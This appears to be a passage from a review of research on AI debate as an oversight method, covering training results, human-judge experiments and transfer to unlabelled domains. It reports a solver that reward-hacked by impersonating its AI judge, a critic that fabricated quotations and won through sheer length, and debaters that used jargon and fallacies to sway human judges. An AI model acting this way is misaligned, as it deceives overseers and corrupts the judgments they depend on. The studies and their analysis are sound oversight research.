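*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on training. One model learned both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, while a weaker model judged the solutions. The solver's reward was $r$, the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was $1-r$. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

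Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate with a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without one. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't have the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

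The critic did not become honest, though. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, and against a weaker judge it made up quotations from the solution. In a separate experiment that did use labels, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, a decision-accuracy reward. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions correctly itself.

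Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but these two conditions may indicate when a critic is worth adding, and developers can check both before training.

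### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave people short debates about little-known technologies. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after consultancy. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people, so the improvement is statistically significant, but the final score is not clearly better than guessing. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

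Debate can also be skewed by the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

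The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average attempt at manipulation might have less effect. They also manipulated one side at a time, whereas in training both debaters could learn the same tricks. Even so, debate does not solve the problem of shared mistakes, because if judges already lean towards a wrong answer, the debater defending it starts with an advantage.

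### From known answers to unknown ones

Developers could also train an explainer where answers are available and use it where they aren't. What has to carry over is its ability to tell which answer is right, as well as its skill at explaining. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone, 75% with hints that point to the right answer, and 35% with hints that point to the wrong one (invented figures). If a share $a$ of the hints point the right way, accuracy is

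$$35\%+40\%\times a$$

An explainer that is right on 80% of familiar cases raises recipients' accuracy to 67%. If it is right on only 55% of cases in a new field, their accuracy falls to 57%, which is worse than with no explanation. The explanations could be just as clear and persuasive as before, and without labels nobody would notice the drop.

There is little direct evidence on such transfer. Liang and colleagues' hindsight training on shopping raised a model's average score on hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43. But those tests measured the model's own answers rather than anyone's decisions.

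Carro and colleagues tested whether people could apply what they learned from a debate to a new question. After a debate on one question about a technology, some participants answered a different question about the same technology. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% beforehand, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had also written the questions so that one general belief suggested the answers to both.

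Success on checkable questions is only weak evidence of success on uncheckable ones. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* starts with checkable tasks because a method that fails there will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones. The group worries, however, that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become convincing faster than they become accurate.

A direct test of transfer would hide answers that the researchers have:

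1. Train the explainer in one field and freeze it.
2. Choose several other fields, increasingly unlike the first, in which experts can answer questions that the recipients cannot.
3. Randomly give recipients the trained explanations, an untrained model's explanations, the AI's recommendation alone, or nothing.
4. Score their decisions against the experts' answers, with separate results for questions on which recipients share a common misconception.

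A stricter version would use questions that nobody could answer during training, such as whether a new experiment will replicate, and score the decisions once the results arrive. If the benefit shrank steadily as the fields became less familiar, developers should expect little from the explainer where no answers exist. If the benefit persisted, they would have some reason to use it there, although questions that nobody can ever check may differ from those in the test.
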